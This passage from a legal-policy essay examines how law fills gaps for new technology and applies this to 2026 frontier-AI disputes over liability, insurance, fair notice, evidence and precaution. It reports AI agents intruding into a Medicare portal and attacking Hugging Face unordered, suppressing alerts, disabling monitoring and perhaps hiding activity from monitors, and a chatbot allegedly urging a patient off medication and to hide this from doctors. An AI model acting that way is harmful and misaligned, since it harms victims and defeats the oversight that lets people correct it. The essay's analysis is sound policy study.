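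Developers may also have too little incentive to join Ball's system, because protection from lawsuits is valuable only to a company that expects to lose them. While liability for users' crimes stays this uncertain, a developer might reasonably decide to stay out and defend itself in court. To make the system work, a legislature might first have to make developers more clearly liable, which few of the system's supporters are asking for.

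A legislature could offer a weaker form of protection instead. The AI Act presumes that a developer that follows an official European technical standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. An American statute could presume that a certified developer had been careful, and let the victim prove otherwise. The developer would still have reason to make the $2 million fix, because if it didn't, its emails about the fix would be the victim's best evidence. In a suit over Astra, a plaintiff would probably begin with the company's finding that the model had become harder to monitor.

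## What the cases share, and where frontier AI differs from them

In every dispute from the *Lotus* prosecution to the release of GPT-6 Astra, someone did something that the law at the time did not clearly address, and someone else had to decide whether it was lawful.

| Case | Who acted | What the law had not foreseen | Default applied | Principle that filled the gap | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
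| *Lotus*, 1927 | Turkey | Trying a foreign officer for a collision on the high seas | Permission | None needed | After |
| *Malone*, London, 1979 | Police and Post Office | Telephone tapping | Permission | None found | After |
| *Malone*, Strasbourg, 1984 | United Kingdom | The same tapping | Prohibition unless clear law allowed it | Legal limits on official power | After |
| Nuclear weapons opinion, 1996 | Nuclear-armed states | Nuclear weapons | Permission for the weapon, limits on its use | Distinction; no unnecessary suffering | Before |
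| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Armies | Machines that choose targets | Disputed | The same two, proportionality and perhaps the Martens Clause | Before, through weapons reviews |
| Trail Smelter, 1938 and 1941 | A Canadian company | Smoke crossing a border | General principle | No serious harm to a neighbouring state | Both |
| *The T.J. Hooper*, 1932 | A tug owner | Radio receivers | General principle | Reasonable care | After |
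| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI's agent | An intrusion that no person ordered | Undecided | Perhaps due diligence | After |
| Hugging Face suits, 2026 | OpenAI | A break-in that no person intended | Undecided | Unfair competition; public nuisance | After, with orders sought for the future |
| Nonprofits' suit, 2026 | Five developers | More capable models | Undecided | Unfair competition | Mostly before |
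| Release of Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | A model graded "Critical" | Permission in the US; a duty to reduce risk in the EU | Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Before |

Permission by default won outright only in the *Lotus* case and in Megarry's court. In both, a state had acted and the judges found no legal right that it had infringed. Where someone could show an infringed right or physical damage, such as scorched crops or sunken cargo, a general principle usually applied even though no rule named the technology. The side that wanted freedom to act often accepted that such a principle applied. Canada accepted that it had to protect its neighbour, and the nuclear powers accepted that humanitarian law applied, so the parties argued about what the principle required. Very few gaps in the rules reach court, though, and no court has finally decided any of the AI disputes, so it is only a prediction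 that judges will treat them the same way.

### Weighing an ability that has many uses

When a judge weighs a nightclub's noise against its neighbours' sleep, the judge knows where and when the noise occurs and whom it affects. An army lawyer can at least ask who is in the affected area. A general-purpose model has no single use to weigh in this way.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a case similar to that of the developer whose model talks patients out of treatment. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, drew up a day-by-day plan that cut her medication from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days, and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered them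 in court when the report appeared. The company says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. A patient whose doctor has ordered a gradual reduction might want help with the same kind of schedule.

A court can decide whether a defendant should have taken a particular precaution without weighing the benefits and harms of the ability itself. Hand asked only whether the tug owner should have bought a radio, not whether the tug trade did more good than harm. Wan's parents make a similarly narrow argument, that OpenAI should have made its limit on medication advice as firm as its limit on reproducing copyrighted text. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users can't override the copyright limit, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority.

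Suppose that limit would prevent ten deaths a year and send 100,000 people to a pharmacist instead. A jury could weigh those effects against each other. It could also hear evidence that some of the 100,000 would never reach a pharmacist and would stop taking their drugs abruptly, in which case the limit would also cause deaths.

This reply works for release and for individual safeguards, but much less well for the decision to train a model. Before training ends, nobody has a list of the model's uses or the precautions they require, and even later the list may be incomplete. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning from Anthropic's share-offering documents that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

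The difficulty is clearest in the nonprofits' suit, because it would forbid any model more capable than today's, whatever people used it for. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also rely on a California public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. This would let a judge consider a narrower question, whether the companies are developing their models safely. But the policy presumably promotes development as well as safety, which makes it an awkward basis for a freeze.

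### Losses larger than the company

Even the richest developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. Anthropic, for example, had to disclose its finances in a registration statement, called an S-1, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at about $131 billion. The sale was expected to raise another $79.4 billion and pushed the company's market value to around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

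If a company worth $2 trillion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage with its next model, assuming anyone could measure such a chance, the expected harm would be $10 billion. But the owners could lose only the $2 trillion their company is worth, so their own expected loss would be $2 billion.

| Cost of removing the risk | Worth it for everyone? | Worth it for the owners? |
|---|---|---|
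| $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion | Yes | No |
| $20 billion | No | No |

Liability fails to deter in the middle row. A company worth $1 billion would spend no more than $1 million on the same risk, so in this respect the largest developers are the easiest to deter.

Compensation is a bigger problem than deterrence. After a disaster on this scale, the shares would probably be worthless, and victims would have to claim against the company's cash. About $210 billion in cash would cover only about 2% of $10 trillion in losses, and the company's suppliers would also want a share. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* lists commitments for computing power of more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, though The New Republic cites a lower figure, $475 billion over the next decade.

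Companies normally insure against losses they can't pay. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay 0.003 per cent of the loss in the example.

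The market for AI insurance may grow, as it did for cyber insurance. National Law Review compares AI with hacking, which ordinary policies at first covered without mentioning it. Insurers then excluded hacking from those policies and later sold separate cyber policies. A larger market should help with everyday claims, but less with a catastrophe. An insurer pays for one customer's fire out of the premiums of customers who had none, but a failure of a widely used model could hit all the insurer's customers at once.

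Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to cover the gap, which in the example is the $8 billion of expected harm that the owners ignore. If the same carelessness is also expected to cause four small accidents, courts could add $2 billion to the damages in each. The owners would then face the full $10 billion and would pay before any disaster. But the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be upheld. So an accident that did $5 million of damage would seldom support more than about $45 million in punitive damages, far less than the $2 billion the proposal requires.

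The Florida Attorney General is instead asking a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable for the harm he allegedly caused. Altman's fortune would add little to the victims' fund in a disaster of this size, but executives could make different decisions if they risked their own money as well as the company's.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor operators buy as much private insurance as they can get and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. It also caps their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion, which leaves the public exposed to losses above that amount. The Act operates alongside strict licensing, so it is a poor argument for relying on liability alone.

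### Punishing people for rules they could not have known

A developer accused under a general principle will say that nobody told it what the principle required. American courts take this objection seriously in criminal cases. They strike down a statute as *void for vagueness* if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it lets the police decide for themselves whom to arrest. In 1972 the Supreme Court overturned a Jacksonville ordinance that let the police arrest people for wandering about with no lawful purpose.

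The Constitution also forbids *ex post facto* laws, which make an act criminal after somebody has done it. Judges can't do the same thing by unexpectedly broadening an old statute. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students sat down in a drugstore restaurant that served only white customers and refused to leave. South Carolina's trespass law covered people who entered after a warning to stay out, but nobody had warned the students before they entered. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the law to also cover refusing to leave. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

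Negligence law offers almost no protection of this kind. Hand decided in 1932 what a tug owner should have supplied in March 1928. Criminal law is stricter about notice partly because a conviction can mean prison and disgrace, and vague criminal laws let officials prosecute people they dislike. The difference also exists partly because in a negligence case the loss has already happened and somebody has to bear it. If a court excused a careless driver because nobody had defined "reasonable", the injured cyclist would have to pay for treating a broken leg.

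Attorney General Bonta's principle, that people shouldn't do dangerous things without proper safeguards, would almost certainly be too vague to be a criminal offence, but it roughly describes the existing law of negligence.

Civil penalties and punitive damages fall between the two. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil. But in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it overturned a $2 million punitive award over a repainted car that had lost about $4,000 in value, partly because BMW had no fair notice of so severe a penalty. California's claim for penalties against OpenAI is therefore more open to a fair-notice objection than its request for an injunction, which itself gives notice if the judge words it precisely.

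*Flipside* also said that requiring intent can make a statute less vague, since a person who means to do the forbidden thing is less likely to be caught unawares. The intent requirement makes the hacking laws hard to use against OpenAI, but it also protects people from unfair surprise, so a legislature that removed it would have to write the rest of the offence more clearly.

Frontier developers have less reason than most defendants to complain of surprise, because they write their own safety policies and their leaders ask for regulation. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules and pointed to their companies' decisions to pause testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Those decisions make it hard for the companies to argue that they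 didn't know what safety meant, since they could tell when their own models weren't safe enough.

Schuett and colleagues likewise assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, and accept that more specific rules might be better if they can't. That assumption is reasonable for a company worth $2 trillion, but would be much less so for a university group that publishes a modified copy of somebody else's model.

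### The developer's records

In the tug case, lawyers could ask four other captains why they had sheltered from the storm. But to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, a plaintiff needs test results, alarms and messages that OpenAI holds. The Associated Press quotes Bonta's complaint that the "true extent" of the company's violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency. A coalition of state attorneys general, including Iowa's, has also demanded more openness about the breach.

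Some of the records may be missing even inside the company, because its agents have been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The Trail arbitrators did not face this problem, since smoke could not turn off the gas recorders.

Victims can more easily show what happened when the harm occurs in a conversation, because a chatbot usually leaves its user a transcript. Wan's parents can describe the plan in detail, but they still need OpenAI's files to show what the company had found in testing GPT-4o before she used it.

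American courts have strong tools for obtaining a company's internal records. During *discovery*, a stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, including embarrassing ones. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them out of the case, a judge can tell the jury to assume that the records would have hurt its defence. These tools have made internal memos from other industries public, and they should work on an AI company's memos too.

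Securities law also helps, because a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors about its risks. Anthropic says in its filing that progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer would use that sentence to show the jury that Anthropic had foreseen the general danger, though it would not show that anyone had noticed the particular fault. OpenAI has delayed its share sale to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today, so investors and plaintiffs must wait for a comparable document.

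Only someone who has already sued can use discovery, and people don't sue over harm they don't know about. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email. A duty to report incidents would help people who don't know they have been harmed more than any rule of evidence would.

### Slow cases and fast models

The dates of 2026 show how far the courts lag behind the models.

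| Date in 2026 | Models | Incidents, suits and rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 February | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from its consumer app | Bowen Wan reportedly dies the day before |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol | |
| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 4 August | | An appeals court rules on a temporary order in Amazon's suit of November 2025 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | |
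| 29 September | | A nonprofit sues over the Hugging Face attack |
| October | | Wan's parents sue |
| 12 and 16 November | | Four nonprofits sue five developers; California sues OpenAI |

A court ruling may come too late to change the AI model it concerns. OpenAI released Astra 56 days after Sol. The first suit over the July attack came 78 days after the attack ended, when Astra had been out for almost four weeks. Wan's parents sued about eight months after OpenAI withdrew the model they blame, and the company's spokesman pointed out that the model she had used was no longer available. Withdrawing a model is no defence to a claim for damages.

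A final judgment takes far longer. The Authors Guild and The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and the parties in both cases were still exchanging evidence in December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*. But a suit by the German music-rights society GEMA led to a ruling about a year after filing.

Courts could be slow in the past too. The tug case took four years from storm to appeal, although the court in The Hague decided *Lotus* in thirteen months. The bigger difference is that the technology changed more slowly then. A radio receiver in 1932 did much the same job as one in 1928. If the California case took four years and OpenAI kept releasing a model every 56 days, it would release about 26 before the judgment. The company may not keep up that pace, since it has paused training its most capable models.

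A ruling under a general principle can still apply after the model it concerned has been replaced. Hand's question about a cheap precaution applies to a network monitor as well as to a radio. If a judge held that OpenAI should have monitored its agents' internet traffic during hacking tests, the ruling would apply equally to the next model. But the ruling would be of little use if later models could hide their activity from the monitor, and the evidence about suppressed alerts suggests that this is a real possibility.

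Companies also change their behaviour before a court makes them. OpenAI tightened its testing within months of the July attack, but it began before anyone had sued, so publicity and its own alarm may explain the change. A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks if the plaintiff seems likely to win. Amazon obtained one against Perplexity and then lost it on appeal. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests that lawyers are wary of seeking such an order to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

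### Permission first or proof of safety first

Legislatures can avoid some of these delays by deciding in advance who must act while the danger is uncertain. Here two policy traditions disagree.

Supporters of *permissionless innovation* want people to be free to try new technologies without asking first. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in a 2014 book of that name that nobody can list a technology's benefits beforehand, and that courts, competitors and users can correct most harms as they appear. Regulators get blamed for approving a dangerous product, but hardly anyone notices when their caution delays a cure. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued in 1988 that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and learning from them.

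OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have made a similar argument for releasing AI broadly. According to the Los Angeles Times, they want more of the world to help build "resilience", the ability of people and institutions to withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. This argument has some force in cybersecurity, because a hospital with access to a strong model can look for its own weaknesses before a criminal does.

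In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a version of the *precautionary principle*. They agreed not to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't ban anything, but stronger versions require anyone who wants to act to prove first that the activity is safe, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. The best argument for precaution is that trial and error works only when people can correct their errors. A society can learn from a hacked server, but it may not recover from an engineered pandemic.

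Both sides treat irreversible harm differently from other harm. Thierer accepts restrictions in advance if those who want them show that the harm is catastrophic, irreversible and imminent. Supporters of precaution answer that this evidence may not appear until the harm occurs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to stronger versions of precaution because delay can also cause irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times.

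On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment. The blogger thezvi interprets the company's filing to mean that it won't slow frontier development unilaterally. A developer can hold both positions, but only a law would oblige it to keep the promise.

An example shows why it matters so much whether a release can be undone. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for two years but has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. A year of study would reveal the flaw, whether or not the model is released. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and a flaw would eventually do $200 billion of damage. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model after a year, when the damage would have reached $20 billion.

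| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $20 billion | $20 billion | Zero |
| Wait a year, then release if safe | $9 billion | Zero | $9 billion |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if flawed | $19 billion | $2 billion | $17 billion |

The chance of a flaw is the same in every row. Waiting is better than publishing the weights, as a supporter of precaution would expect, but hosting the model is better than waiting, as Thierer would expect.

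The result assumes that people can find the flaw without releasing the model. If only real use would reveal it, waiting a year would achieve nothing. Anthropic's warning about capabilities that appear after deployment suggests that this will sometimes happen, which favours hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights. But hosting is safe enough only if the damage in the first year is tolerable. Being able to withdraw a model after a year does very little good if the model might help someone start a pandemic in its first week.
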